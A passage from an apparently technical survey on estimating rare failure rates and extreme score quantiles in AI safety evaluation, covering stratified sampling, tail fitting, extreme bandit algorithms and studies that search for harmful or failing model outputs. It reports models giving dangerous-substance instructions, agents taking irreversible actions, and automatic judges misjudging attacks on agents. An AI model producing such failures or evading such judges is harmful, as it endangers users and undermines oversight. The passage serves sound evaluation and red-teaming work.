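4. Carry out the remaining runs and estimate the quantile from all of them.

Cannamela and colleagues prove that, as the number of runs grows, the variance approaches that of the best split.

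They tested both versions on an invented function, 0.95x²[1 + 0.5 cos(10x) + 0.5 cos(20x)], where x follows a standard normal distribution. The fast approximate model was x², which follows the general trend but not the oscillations. The true 95th percentile is 3.66. The following table gives the standard deviation of the estimates over 10,000 repetitions.

| Method | 2,000 runs | 200 runs |
|---|---|---|
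| Plain random sampling | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Plain sampling, corrected with the cheap model | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| Two strata, learned split | 0.28 | not reported |
| Three strata, learned split | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Four strata, fixed equal split | not reported | 0.38 |

Adding a third stratum made a large difference. With a single boundary at the 95th percentile, the lower stratum mixed inputs far below the quantile with inputs close to it. A second boundary at the 85th percentile separated them. The procedure gave 58% of the 2,000 runs to the stratum between the 85th and 95th percentiles and 32% to the stratum above it. The variance fell by a factor of 7.6 compared with plain sampling.

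With 200 runs, the variance fell by a factor of 4.8, but learning the split had no visible advantage over fixing it in advance. The learned shares also varied widely. The lowest stratum received 14% of the runs on average, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. With 100 runs, the procedure failed because some pilots gave the lowest stratum a share of zero. Cannamela and colleagues recommend a fixed split with so few runs.

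More extreme quantiles need much larger pilots. Suppose the pilot in the two-tail example has 1,000 runs in each stratum and the target is the 1-in-10,000 quantile. In about four pilots out of five, no run from the common stratum scores above the estimated quantile. Neyman's rule then gives all later runs to the rare stratum, although its best share is only 15%. With 10,000 runs in total, the large-sample formula gives a variance about seven times the minimum. Giving every stratum a minimum share, or mixing Neyman's rule with proportional allocation, reduces this risk, as it does for failure rates.

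#### The nuclear-reactor application

Cannamela and colleagues applied the method to a simulated nuclear accident in which a large pipe break drains the reactor's coolant. They wanted to estimate the 95th percentile of the peak temperature of the fuel's metal casing. The simulation had 53 uncertain inputs, each run took 20 minutes, and the exercise allowed fewer than 250 runs.

They used 30 runs to identify the most influential inputs and fit a simple linear model, which explained only 9% of the variation in temperature. They then made 200 runs with a fixed split across strata based on this model, and repeated the test once. For comparison, they made 1,000 plain random runs, which would take about two weeks on a single processor.

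| Method | Full simulation runs | Estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random sampling | 1,000 | 928°C | 6°C |
| Plain random sampling | 200 | 926°C | 12°C |
| Strata from the linear model, first test | 30 + 200 | 928°C | 7°C |
| Strata from the linear model, second test | 30 + 200 | 929°C | 10°C |
| Strata from a Gaussian process | 100 + 200 | 917°C | 9°C |
| Linear model's own prediction | 30 | 932°C | near 0 |
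| Gaussian process's own prediction | 100 | 912°C | near 0 |

The stratified estimates were more precise than those from plain sampling with 200 runs, though the size of the gain is uncertain. Cannamela and colleagues estimated each standard deviation by resampling the results of a single experiment, and two tests with the same design gave standard deviations of 7°C and 10°C.

The Gaussian process, a more flexible statistical model, explained 66% of the variation but did not improve the estimate. Cannamela and colleagues attribute this to its poor accuracy near the quantile. They measure that accuracy by the correlation between whether the full simulation exceeds its 95th percentile and whether the statistical model exceeds its own. The correlation was 0.54 for the linear model and 0.37 for the Gaussian process.

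This correlation is the right way to judge a fast model for this purpose, but the estimate of 917°C is weak evidence for that. It differs from the 1,000-run estimate by 11°C, which is only about one standard error. A poor fast model makes a stratified estimate less precise, but does not bias it when the sample is large. The fast models' own predictions, in contrast, have standard deviations near zero because the models can be run a million times, but these figures leave out the models' errors.

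The near-zero figures matter for AI evaluation because an automatic judge can also score millions of outputs. The 1-in-10,000 quantile of its scores will look very precise even if it scores the worst answers incorrectly. As with failure rates, it is safer to use the judge only to form strata.

Cannamela and colleagues also used the fast model for importance sampling, with similar results in the reactor application. In a test with two inputs and 200 runs, importance sampling was the most precise method, with a standard deviation of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for fixed strata and 0.52 for plain sampling. But it did not work for the function based on x², because large values of x² occur at both ends of the distribution of x and the method could shift the sampling towards only one region.

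### The limit of direct counting

Estimating the quantile by adding up weights from the highest score down works only if some runs score above the quantile. In the two-tail example, with proportional allocation of 10,000 runs, an average of 0.1 runs score above the 1-in-100,000 quantile. Each run has a weight of 1 in 10,000, which already exceeds the target probability, so the highest score becomes the estimate. In 90% of experiments, this estimate is below the true quantile.

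With the best split, 9,993 runs go to the rare stratum, and about ten of them score above the quantile. The estimate has a relative error of 16%. For the 1-in-a-million quantile, which is 99, the same runs would produce only one score above it on average. Estimating much more extreme quantiles requires fitting a curve to the highest scores.

The best split also depends on knowing that the common stratum has a light tail. Seven common runs can't confirm this. Even if none scores above 30, the 95% upper bound on the share of common outputs that do is 35%. Equal allocation lowers that bound to 0.06%, still 60 times the target probability. By the rule of three, the evaluator would need about 300,000 common runs with no score above 30 to show that the common stratum adds less than 1 in 100,000 to the tail probability.

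An evaluator who needs only an upper limit on the quantile can use the highest score from a random sample of real traffic. Cannamela and colleagues mention this approach, known as Wilks's formula, for nuclear simulations. The highest of n scores is above y_t with probability 1 − (1−t)^n. This probability reaches 95% with 59 runs for the 95th percentile and with about 300,000 runs for the 1-in-100,000 quantile. It also takes about 300,000 runs, all without failures, to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 100,000.

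### The worst failure probability among many prompts

An evaluator can also estimate an extreme quantile of the failure probability q_i across prompts, because a few prompts may have a much higher q_i than the rest. Those prompts matter most if people share prompts that work, because one prompt that reliably gets a harmful answer can then cause many failures.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) predicts the highest failure probability among N prompts from real use. It uses a quantile, the failure probability that only one prompt in N exceeds. The 99th percentile roughly estimates the worst of 100 prompts, and the 99.99th percentile the worst of 10,000. The actual maximum varies by chance and exceeds the quantile about 63% of the time when N is large.

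If the evaluator knew every tested prompt's q_i, the same allocation rule would apply. S_h would be the share of prompts in stratum h with a failure probability above the quantile, and n_h would be the number of prompts instead of runs. But the evaluator has to estimate each q_i by running the prompt repeatedly.

Using too few runs per prompt makes the worst prompts look worse than they are. Suppose every hazardous prompt fails exactly 5% of the time. With ten runs each, about one prompt in 1,000 will fail four or more times by chance, so the 1-in-1,000 quantile of the observed failure rates is 40%. That quantile falls to 13% with 100 runs each and about 7% with 1,000. Testing more prompts does not remove this error, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the quantile of the observed rates, which is still above the true 5%.

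The estimate of the average failure rate has no such bias, but to estimate an extreme quantile across prompts, the evaluator has to balance the number of prompts against the number of runs per prompt.

Gordy and Juneja (2008), in *Nested Simulation in Portfolio Risk Measurement*, analyze this balance for a bank that simulates many market scenarios and values its investments in each one with further random runs. They show that noise in these valuations usually makes large losses look more likely than they are, with a bias roughly inversely proportional to the number of runs per scenario. The variance falls as the number of scenarios grows. For a large budget, the mean squared error of the estimated probability of a large loss is smallest when the number of runs per scenario grows as the cube root of the budget and the number of scenarios grows as its two-thirds power. With eight times the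 budget, the bank would double the runs per scenario and quadruple the scenarios.

They find that a fairly small number of runs per scenario can be enough, particularly for a portfolio with many investments, because errors in the investments' values partly cancel out. Errors don't cancel this way in pass-or-fail results for a single prompt, and the estimate of q_i has a large relative error when q_i is small. A prompt that fails on average once in 1,000 runs will show no failures in 100 runs about 90% of the time, and an evaluator then cannot distinguish it from a prompt that never fails.

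Jones and colleagues faced this problem when they measured how often Claude 3.5 Haiku gave useful instructions for making dangerous substances. They sampled 100 outputs per prompt, or 500 for substances where fewer than ten prompts had produced any failure. At that rate, 10,000 prompts require at least a million outputs. In most of their other experiments, they avoided repeated sampling by calculating the model's probability of writing one specific harmful answer. This takes a single pass through the model but misses other harmful answers to the same prompt.

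Their forecasts extrapolate to larger numbers of prompts from only the ten highest failure probabilities, so they suggest saving runs by stopping early on prompts that are unlikely to be among the worst. However, early stopping gives chance results more influence. In the example where every prompt fails 5% of the time, the prompts kept after the first ten runs are those that failed more often by chance. The evaluator should use those runs only to select prompts, and then estimate the selected prompts' failure probabilities from new runs.

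## Moving samples towards heavier tails

In the two-tail example, the best split for the 1-in-100,000 quantile gives the rare stratum almost all the runs. An evaluator can choose this split only after learning that the rare stratum has the heavier tail. Sequential rules estimate the tails from the scores seen so far and send later runs to the strata whose tails look heaviest. Many published rules of this kind are designed to find the highest possible score, which calls for a different split from estimating how often high scores occur.

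### The tail index

Many heavy tails fall approximately as a power of the score:

S_h(y) ≈ C_h y^(−α_h)

The exponent α_h is the tail index, and C_h sets the scale. A smaller index means a heavier tail. Doubling the score divides the tail probability by 4 if the index is 2 and by 32 if it is 5. Some papers, including *Data-Driven Sequential Sampling for Tail Risk Mitigation* (Ahn and Kim, 2025), call 1/α_h the tail index instead. An exponential tail, like that of the common stratum in the two-tail example, falls faster than any power law, so it has no finite index.

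The highest of n scores from a stratum is usually near the level that one score in n exceeds, which is (nC_h)^(1/α_h). If α_h is above 1, the average highest score is about

(nC_h)^(1/α_h) Γ(1 − 1/α_h)

where Γ is the gamma function. As n grows, the stratum with the smallest index eventually produces the highest scores, whatever the scales and averages are.

A stratum with a low average can therefore produce most of the extreme scores. *Max K-armed bandit* (Achab, Clémençon and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the source with the highest average, 3.7, has a tail index of 15. The highest of 100,000 samples from it averages only 7.7. Another source has an average of 3 and a tail index of 1.5, and the highest of 100,000 samples from it averages about 5,800. In the two-tail example, both strata have an average score of 1, but the highest of 10,000 scores averages about 10 in the common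 stratum and 176 in the rare one.

### ExtremeHunter

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses one of several sources with unknown payoffs and sees only the payoff from the chosen source. The learner usually aims for a high total, but in an extreme bandit problem only the highest payoff counts. *Extreme bandits* (Carpentier and Valko, 2014) gives the example of finding a compromised computer by looking for the largest burst of outgoing connections. For an evaluator, the sources are strata and the payoffs are severity scores.

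One measure of an algorithm is its extreme regret, which is the expected highest score from spending all n samples on the best single stratum, minus the expected highest score that the algorithm finds with n samples.

Their algorithm, ExtremeHunter, assumes that every tail is second-order Pareto:

|S_h(y) − C_h y^(−α_h)| ≤ C′ y^(−α_h(1+β_h))

The second-order parameter β_h describes how quickly the tail approaches an exact power law. If it is small, the power law may appear only at very high scores. Earlier work assumed the whole distribution had a known form, which is much more restrictive.

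ExtremeHunter works as follows:

1. Draw a minimum number of samples from every stratum.
2. Estimate 1/α_h and C_h for each stratum, with a margin of error for each estimate.
3. Add the margins to the estimates and calculate the average highest score that the stratum would then produce in n samples.
4. Sample the stratum with the largest result, update its estimates and repeat from step 3.

The value in step 3 is called an optimistic index. If ĝ_h is the estimate of 1/α_h, and e_g and e_C are the two margins, the index is

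((Ĉ_h + e_C) n)^(ĝ_h + e_g) Γ(1 − ĝ_h − e_g)

It is infinite if ĝ_h + e_g is 1 or more. As in MC-UCB, the margins keep the algorithm from ruling out a stratum before sampling it enough.

The user must supply a number b, no larger than any β_h, to calculate the margins. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the margins shrink as n_h^(−b/(2b+1)), so they are inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of samples when b = 1, but only to the sixth root when b = 0.25. Carpentier and Valko cite a proof that no test can reliably tell two values of β apart across all such distributions, so the algorithm cannot learn b from the data. If the user sets b too high, the margins are too narrow and the algorithm may abandon the heaviest tail too early.

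When every index is above 1 and n is large, Carpentier and Valko prove that the regret, as a fraction of the best expected maximum, is at most of order

n^(−b/((b+1)α*))

where α* is the smallest tail index. With b = 1 and α* = 2, this is n^(−1/4), so halving the bound takes 16 times as many samples. The proof also requires a minimum number of samples per stratum of order (log n)^6 when b = 1. For a budget of 10,000 this is about 600,000, apart from a constant, so the theorem offers little guidance for budgets of that size.

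Carpentier and Valko compared ExtremeHunter with two other algorithms: UCB, which looks for the stratum with the highest average, and ThresholdAscent, an earlier extreme-bandit method without a proven guarantee. In a test on three strata that followed exact power laws with indices 5, 1.1 and 2, the stratum with the heaviest tail also had the highest average. ExtremeHunter eventually gave that stratum most of the 10,000 samples, but UCB found it sooner.

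In another test, the heaviest-tailed source returned zero 80% of the time and otherwise followed a power law with index 1.1. Its average was 2.2, compared with 3 for a source with index 1.5. UCB settled on the source with the higher average and did worst, while ExtremeHunter did best. ExtremeHunter also did best on recorded network traffic from five laptops.

### Later algorithms

Achab and colleagues proved a tighter bound for ExtremeHunter. If b is at least 1, the regret falls to zero as n grows, whereas the original bound grew with n. They also proved that this rate is the best possible for the algorithm in that case if the other tails are also sufficiently lighter.

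Their analysis showed that, with high probability, ExtremeHunter identifies the right stratum from the initial samples alone. They therefore proposed ExtremeETC, which first samples every stratum equally and then takes all remaining samples from the one with the largest index. It has the same guarantee and needs far less computation, but it cannot recover from a wrong choice. In their simulation with 100,000 samples, equal sampling used about 7,000, and the regret then fell at almost exactly the predicted rate.

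*Extreme Bandits using Robust Statistics* (Bhatt, Li and Samorodnitsky, 2021) introduced Max-Median, an algorithm that doesn't require fitting a power law or supplying b. If the least-sampled stratum has m samples, Max-Median takes the score ranked n_h/m from the top in each stratum h, rounding the rank up, and samples the stratum where this score is highest. With a small and shrinking probability, it picks a stratum at random instead. Bhatt and colleagues prove guarantees for both power-law and exponential tails.

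Baudry, Russac and Kaufmann (2022, *Efficient Algorithms for Extreme Bandits*) require only that, at high enough scores, one stratum's tail probability exceeds every other's by some constant factor greater than 1. They start by observing that comparing the highest scores of two strata is unreliable, because one lucky sample can decide the result. For tail indices of 2 and 3, their bound on the probability of a wrong comparison falls only as about 1/√n.

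Baudry and colleagues instead divide each stratum's samples into batches, take the highest score in each batch, and compare strata by a quantile of these maxima, such as the median. The probability of a wrong comparison then falls exponentially with the number of batches, provided the batches are large enough. They use this quantile of maxima, or QoMax, in two algorithms. QoMax-ETC samples all strata equally at first and then chooses one, while QoMax-SDA keeps comparing the strata.

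The table below gives the average share of samples that the algorithms sent to the heaviest-tailed stratum over 10,000 runs of 50,000 samples each.

| Algorithm | Five power laws | Ten exponential tails | Twenty normal distributions | Three strata, heaviest usually zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QoMax-SDA, median of maxima | 92% | 81% | 76% | 14% |
| QoMax-SDA, 90th percentile of maxima | 93% | 80% | 84% | 36% |
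| ExtremeHunter | 79% | 15% | 14% | 87% |
| ExtremeETC | 71% | 13% | 11% | 79% |
| Max-Median | 72% | 59% | 0% | 1% |
| ThresholdAscent | 53% | 27% | 18% | 43% |

ExtremeHunter did badly on exponential and normal distributions, where its power-law assumption is false. But it did best in the last test, which repeats the earlier test that had a source that usually returns zero. Only a small fraction of the samples in that test follow the power law, and ExtremeHunter looks specifically for it. Rare failures can produce similar data, with many harmless scores and a few very high ones.

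The averages can also hide complete failures. On the five power laws, Max-Median gave the best stratum fewer than 35 of the 50,000 samples in at least a quarter of the repetitions, and nearly all of them in most others. Baudry and colleagues attribute this to too little exploration and point out a possible error in the proof of Max-Median's guarantee. They also could not reproduce Bhatt and colleagues' finding that Max-Median did best on the same normal distributions.

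Many severity scores have a maximum, such as 100, so a power law can hold only below it. Bhatt and colleagues note that with bounded scores, any algorithm that keeps sampling every stratum eventually has no regret. Rezaei Balef, Vernade and Eggensperger (2025), in *Put CASH on Bandits*, study bounded scores in the problem of choosing among types of machine-learning model. Their algorithm, MaxUCB, adds a bonus of (a log t/n_h)² to the highest score so far in each stratum, where t is the number of samples taken and a controls the amount of exploration. It works well when many scores lie close to the maximum, as they did in the model-selection data. When failures are rare, few scores lie there, and the guarantee for MaxUCB is weak.

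### Why finding the maximum is not estimation

An extreme bandit algorithm succeeds by giving nearly all its samples to one stratum, but an evaluator who wants the overall tail probability Σ w_h S_h(y) also has to measure what the other strata contribute.

Suppose that, in the two-tail example, such an algorithm gives 9,900 of 10,000 runs to the rare stratum and 100 to the common stratum. The 1-in-1,000 quantile is 7.06, and 85% of the outputs above it come from the common stratum. But in 92% of experiments, none of the 100 common runs scores above 7.06, and the estimated tail probability is then about 0.00015 instead of 0.001. With this split, the variance of the direct-counting estimate is about 92 times the minimum.

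Extreme bandit algorithms also ignore the weights. They would concentrate samples on a stratum with a millionth of the traffic if it had the heaviest tail, even if its contribution mattered only at scores far above those the evaluator cares about. The highest score found shows that an output can score that high, but not how often this happens.

Choosing the safest of several systems requires another split. Ahn and Kim study how to find the system with the lightest tail, for example among self-driving algorithms, and prove that the best split gives every system a fixed share of the budget. If two systems have tail indices of 2 and 3, their formula gives 53% of the samples to the first and 47% to the second. An extreme bandit algorithm would give nearly all of them to the first.

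Ahn and Kim also show that comparing estimated tail indices works better than counting large losses when the threshold is so high that some systems rarely exceed it. But if two systems share the lightest tail index, comparing indices selects the wrong one at least half the time, even with many samples. They then compare fitted tail probabilities, which also reflect the scale of each system's tail.

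### The split for fitted tails

When too few runs score above y, an evaluator can fit a curve to the scores above a lower threshold u_h and extrapolate it. For a power-law tail, the steps are:

1. Count the runs above u_h. If there are k_h of them, k_h/n_h estimates S_h(u_h).
2. Average ln(score/u_h) over these k_h runs to estimate 1/α_h.
3. Estimate S_h(y) as (k_h/n_h)(u_h/y)^α̂_h.

Step 2 works because, for an exact power law, the logarithms follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/α_h. The standard deviation of an exponential distribution equals its mean, so the estimated index has a relative error of about 1/√k_h. The Hill estimator is almost the same as the one in step 2, but uses one of the observed scores as the threshold. *Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation* (2026) traces the Hill estimator to a 1975 paper.

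The best split below is a large-sample derivation from these facts, not an experimental result. Taking logarithms in step 3 gives

ln Ŝ_h(y) = ln(k_h/n_h) − α̂_h ln(y/u_h)

The variance of the first term is about 1/(n_h S_h(u_h)). The variance of the second is α_h² ln²(y/u_h) divided by the same number of expected exceedances. Since α_h ln(y/u_h) equals ln(S_h(u_h)/S_h(y)), let D_h stand for this logarithm. How many runs exceed the threshold does not affect how far they exceed it, so the two errors are independent. The relative variance of the fitted tail probability is therefore about

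(1 + D_h²)/(n_h S_h(u_h))

Multiplying by w_h² S_h(y)² and adding over the strata gives the variance of the overall tail probability. The Lagrange argument for Neyman's rule then gives the best split:

n_h ∝ w_h S_h(y) √((1 + D_h²)/S_h(u_h))

If the thresholds cut off the same fraction of each stratum, such as the top 5%, S_h(u_h) is the same in every stratum and cancels. The number of runs is then proportional to w_h S_h(y) times √(1 + D_h²), a factor that changes slowly. If S_h(y) is 0.001 in one stratum and 0.000001 in another of equal weight, the first should get about 370 times as many runs. Under direct counting, the square-root rule would give it only about 32 times as many.

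The allocation is closer to linear in the tail probability because fitting gives every stratum a similar relative error for the same number of runs. The absolute error is therefore roughly proportional to the tail probability, while under direct counting it is proportional to the square root of that probability.

Two checks support the formula. If u_h equals y, there is no extrapolation, so D_h is zero and the split becomes the square-root rule. The variance also matches the limit in *Second-order refined peaks-over-threshold modelling for heavy-tailed distributions* (2009), which combines a counting error with an index error multiplied by the logarithm of the extrapolation. *The coupling method in extreme value theory* (2019) confirms that the Hill estimator is independent of its threshold in large samples.

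The formula also holds for an exponential tail if the evaluator fits an exponential curve to the amounts by which scores exceed the threshold. The evaluator can therefore apply it to the two-tail example by setting a threshold at the top 5% of each stratum and fitting the correct curve in each.

| Target | Share of outputs above it that come from the rare stratum | Best share of runs, direct counting | Best share of runs, fitted tails |
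|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 15% | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 75% | 14.7% | 45% |
| 1 in 100,000 | almost 100% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

For the 1-in-10,000 target, the rare stratum's share is still well below 75%, because the common stratum requires further extrapolation and its factor √(1 + D_h²) is 7.6 instead of 2.1. With 10,000 runs, the estimated tail probability has a relative error of 16%, compared with 59% for the best split under direct counting. This improvement depends on knowing the correct type of curve.

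### Bias from the wrong curve

The derivation leaves out the error from fitting the wrong curve, which does not shrink as the number of runs grows. Suppose the evaluator fits a power law to the top 5% of scores in the common stratum, where the tail is exponential. With unlimited runs, the estimated tail index is 3.8. At a score of 30.62, the fitted tail probability is about 7 × 10⁻⁶, while the true value is 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. This makes the estimate of the overall tail probability about 70% too high.

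With the wrong curve, the formula would also give the common stratum about 61% of the runs for the same target, although the correct share is almost zero. Other misfits can make a stratum look safer than it is. If its scores look exponential up to the threshold and well beyond it, but a rare kind of request produces much higher scores, the fitted curve will be too low and the rule will direct runs to other strata.

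A higher threshold usually reduces the bias but leaves fewer scores to fit. *Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation* reports a 1998 comparison in which the best number of top scores to use differed between estimators. An evaluator can repeat the calculation with several thresholds and distrust the result if the estimate keeps changing.

### Misdirection by noisy estimates

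Even with the right curve, the best split depends on tail probabilities that the evaluator has to estimate. Suppose two strata each receive half of the traffic and have exact power-law tails, y^(−2) and y^(−3). Their probabilities of exceeding a score of 100 are 0.0001 and 0.000001. With thresholds at the top 10% of each stratum, the best split gives 98% of the runs to the stratum with the y^(−2) tail.

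A pilot of 200 runs per stratum leaves only 20 scores above each threshold. The estimated tail indices then have relative errors of about 22%, and the lighter tail looks heavier in about 10% of pilots.

| Pilot runs per stratum | Scores above each threshold | Chance that the lighter tail looks heavier |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 27% |
| 200 | 20 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.2% |

Suppose the evaluator has 10,000 runs and, after two 200-run pilots, gives the remaining 9,600 to the stratum that seems to have the heavier tail. If that choice is right, the final estimate has a relative error of about 22%. Otherwise, the stratum that produces 99% of the outputs above 100 has only its 20 pilot scores.

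Those 20 scores are also misleading, because the wrong choice mostly follows pilots in which the heavy tail happened to look light. In these pilots, the heavy stratum's estimated index is typically about 2.7 instead of the true 2, and its fitted probability of exceeding 100 is about 0.000009, less than a tenth of the true value. The stratum gets no more runs, so nothing corrects the error. An evaluator who uses early results to decide how to allocate samples for estimating a failure rate has the same problem when those results contain no failures.

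Giving each stratum 5,000 runs from the start avoids this risk, with a relative error of about 31%. For two strata, the variance under equal allocation is at most twice the minimum, as it is under direct counting.

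## Finding failures and estimating their rate

An evaluator who wants failures to study and fix can expect to find the most by giving every run to the stratum with the highest failure rate. The expected number of failures is Σ n_h p_h, so each run in stratum h adds p_h, regardless of the stratum's weight or how many runs it already has. In the running example, giving all 10,000 runs to hazardous requests produces about 500 failures, but it leaves the other two strata untested, and they account for 68% of the overall failure rate P.

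| Allocation of 10,000 runs | Expected failures | Relative error of P |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1.6 | 79% |
| Neyman | 23 | 39% |
| Equal | 170 | 46% |
| 50% hazardous, the rest by Neyman's rule | 253 | 54% |
| 90% hazardous, the rest by Neyman's rule | 451 | 120% |
| All hazardous | 500 | no estimate |

If a share a of the runs goes to hazardous requests and Neyman's rule divides the rest between the other two strata, the test finds about 500a failures and the relative error of P is about 38%/√(1 − a). Raising a from 50% to 90% adds about 200 failures but more than doubles the error. Equal allocation finds more than seven times as many failures as Neyman allocation with an error only seven percentage points higher, so it does well on both counts here.

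These figures assume that the evaluator draws requests at random within each stratum, so every run can count towards both finding failures and estimating their rate. A search that picks out particular prompts breaks this assumption.

### Counting distinct failures

Many failures may come from only a few prompts. In the earlier list of 50 hazardous prompts, five fail half of the time and the rest never fail, so running each prompt 200 times produces about 500 failures, all from those five.

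If the evaluator counts failing prompts instead, extra runs of a prompt have diminishing returns, because a prompt that has already failed isn't counted again. A prompt with failure probability q fails at least once in r runs with probability 1 − (1 − q)^r, and one more run raises this by q(1 − q)^r.

Clean runs also suggest that q is low. Suppose the evaluator's prior for each hazardous prompt is a beta distribution with 0.05 imaginary failures and 0.95 imaginary passes. The chance that the next run fails is 5% for a new prompt, 2.5% after one clean run and 0.1% after 49. After 49 clean runs, the hazardous prompt is only as likely to fail as a new request for sensitive advice. The evaluator should therefore try new hazardous prompts first and repeat old ones only when new ones run out or cost too much.

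*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, by Keita Broadwater and Akin Broadwater, shows how many failing prompts a short test can miss. They used 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark based on regulations and company policies, and two small language models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B. They ran each prompt five times in a first test and another 150 times in a second.

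For Qwen, the unsafe-response rate was 7.50% in the first test and 7.54% in the second, but the number of prompts that failed at least once rose from 771 to 1,554. For Gemma, the rate was 0.63% both times, and the number of failing prompts rose from 84 to 290. Five runs per prompt are enough for an unbiased estimate of the average rate on these prompts, but the number of prompts seen to fail depends on how many times each prompt is run. Even 150 runs have only a 14% chance of exposing a prompt that fails once in 1,000 runs.

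Qwen passed all five runs of the first test on 4,923 prompts but failed on 790 of them in the second test. To predict which ones, Broadwater and Broadwater trained a statistical model on the first test's results and used it to rank the 4,923 prompts by wording and meaning. The top tenth, 493 prompts, contained 201 of the 790 failures, or 25.4%, compared with an expected 10% for a random tenth. At 150 runs per prompt, testing these prompts took 368 runs for each failing prompt found, compared with about 935 for random selection.

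The top tenth for Gemma contained 18.7% of the hidden failures. Ranking prompts by their average similarity to the five closest prompts that had already failed worked almost as well, with the top tenth containing 24.1% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 16.8% for Gemma. An evaluator can therefore get most of the benefit without training a model. Both language models are much weaker than current ones, and a ranking that works on them may not work on newer models. The growth in the number of failing prompts is a more general result because it follows from the formula for repeated runs.

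Errors by the automatic judge make the number of hidden failures uncertain. One of the two researchers labeled 200 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with the judge on 80.0% of them. Of the 90 responses the judge had flagged as failures, 17 were false alarms. The judge had flagged a much larger share of these responses than of those in the benchmark, so this sample does not measure how often the judge flags safe answers in the full test. If the judge wrongly flagged 0.1% of safe answers, 14% of prompts that get only safe answers would appear to fail at least once in 150 runs, close to the 16% of clean prompts that failed for Qwen. Only 3.8% of clean prompts failed for Gemma, so the judge's false alarms must have been rarer there.

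### Searches that learn from early results

In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) studied a search for failures with the highest total impact. They used 70 scenarios in which an AI agent handles airline bookings, and gave each scenario an impact score. For example, a failed request for information scored 1, and a failure involving an irreversible action scored 5.

The method uses Thompson sampling and keeps a beta distribution for the failure rate of each scenario. Before every trial, it draws a random value from each distribution, multiplies it by the scenario's impact score and runs the scenario with the highest product. A scenario with few trials has a wide distribution that sometimes produces a high value, so it still gets run. For untried scenarios, a regression on features such as whether a payment is involved gives an initial estimate of the failure rate.

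With 50 trials, Thompson sampling found failures with a total impact of 215.4 out of a possible 250, compared with 62.2 for spreading the trials evenly. A simpler rule, which usually ran the scenario with the highest product of impact and observed failure rate, reached 205.3, so most of the gain did not depend on Thompson sampling. With 700 trials, Thompson sampling reached 1,054 and the even spread reached 858.

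Failures were common in this test, which makes it easy for the method to learn. The published cost figures imply that about 43% of evenly spread trials failed, although 24 scenarios never failed. If every scenario failed once in 1,000 trials on average, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no failures in 50 trials. The method would then have little to guide it except the impact scores.

The total also counts repeated failures of the same scenario, so it does not show how many different problems the search exposed. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury replayed 824 recorded trials of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with between 6 and 17 trials per scenario. Replay lets them compare all methods on the same outcomes, but a search has to move to another scenario when one runs out of recorded trials. In a live test, the search could keep repeating one scenario that often fails.

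*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which extends a 2025 workshop paper, instead estimates the number of prompts on which a system succeeds with at least a given probability, such as 90%. If γ_i is the current probability that prompt i meets this threshold, the variance of the count is Σ γ_i(1 − γ_i). At each step, the method runs the prompt with the largest expected reduction in this sum, so prompts that are clearly above or below the threshold receive few further runs.

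On two agent benchmarks, this method matched the accuracy of spreading runs evenly while using 43–44% fewer runs on average. It used 40% fewer on 27 web-search questions from GAIA and 47% fewer on 15 simulated household tasks from ALFWorld. Both sets are small, and failures were again common, with the GAIA agent failing about 46% of the time. The models were more recent than those in the other two studies, but they were small versions of GPT-5.4.

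The size of the advantage also depends on how accuracy is defined. Kher and colleagues mainly measured how close each method came to the Bayesian estimate based on all 20 stored runs per task. After ten runs per task, the even spread's error was about three times theirs. They also compared both methods with a plain count of the tasks whose observed success rate exceeded 90%. By that measure, the even spread's error was only 2% larger on ALFWorld and 11% larger on GAIA. Twenty runs per task are too few to show which reference is closer to the truth, because a task with a true success rate of exactly 90% passes all 20 runs 12% of the time.

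On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful prompts, the method saved 54% of runs when the threshold was an 80% refusal rate, but none when it was 95%. The tested model refused 95 of the prompts more than 95% of the time, and confirming this for each prompt at 95% confidence takes 59 refusals in a row. Confirming a rate above 80% takes only 14, which frees runs for the few doubtful prompts. Evaluators of rare failures usually need a high threshold. By the rule of three, showing that a prompt fails less than once in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and changing the order of the runs does not reduce that number.

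Fewer samples can be enough when the evaluator only wants to know which categories are weakest. In *FailureScope*, Saban (2026) sorted tasks into 25 categories by which of 18 models failed them, then tried to rank the categories by how often another model would fail. The main method reserved some tasks for each category. With 50 tasks, its ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the true order, compared with 0.34 for random sampling. With 500 tasks, the two were nearly equal, and a method that chose the most uncertain tasks reached 1.00. The study used only tasks that at least one leading model had failed, so it too provides little evidence about rare failures.

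Saban also found a class of attacks on AI agents for which an automatic judge's estimate of the success rate was off by 73 to 100 percentage points. An evaluator should therefore check a sample of the judge's verdicts against what the agent did before using the verdicts to guide a search.

### Why the failure share of a search is not a rate

The share of runs that fail in a targeted search depends on the search as well as the system. With Thompson sampling, about 87% of the 50 airline trials failed, twice the share for the same agent when trials were spread evenly. In the AIRBench study, 40.8% of the prompts in Qwen's top tenth had a hidden failure, compared with 16.0% of all clean prompts.

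This share also doesn't reliably show whether a system has improved. A better search finds more failures in an unchanged system. After developers fix some of the failures, the search may move to the remaining weak spots and produce the same share as before.

To estimate a failure rate from search results, the evaluator has to know how likely the search was to select each prompt. A rule that always selects the top-ranked tenth of prompts gives the rest no chance of selection, so no weighting can account for them. The evaluator can solve this by also testing a random sample of the lower-ranked prompts.

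In the AIRBench study, the 4,430 clean prompts below Qwen's top tenth contained 589 hidden failures. Testing a random 200 of these prompts would estimate that number with a standard error of about 100. Adding the 201 failures found in the top tenth would give an estimate for all the clean prompts. At 150 runs each, the 200 prompts would take 30,000 runs, on top of about 74,000 for the top tenth.

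### Reweighting the search results

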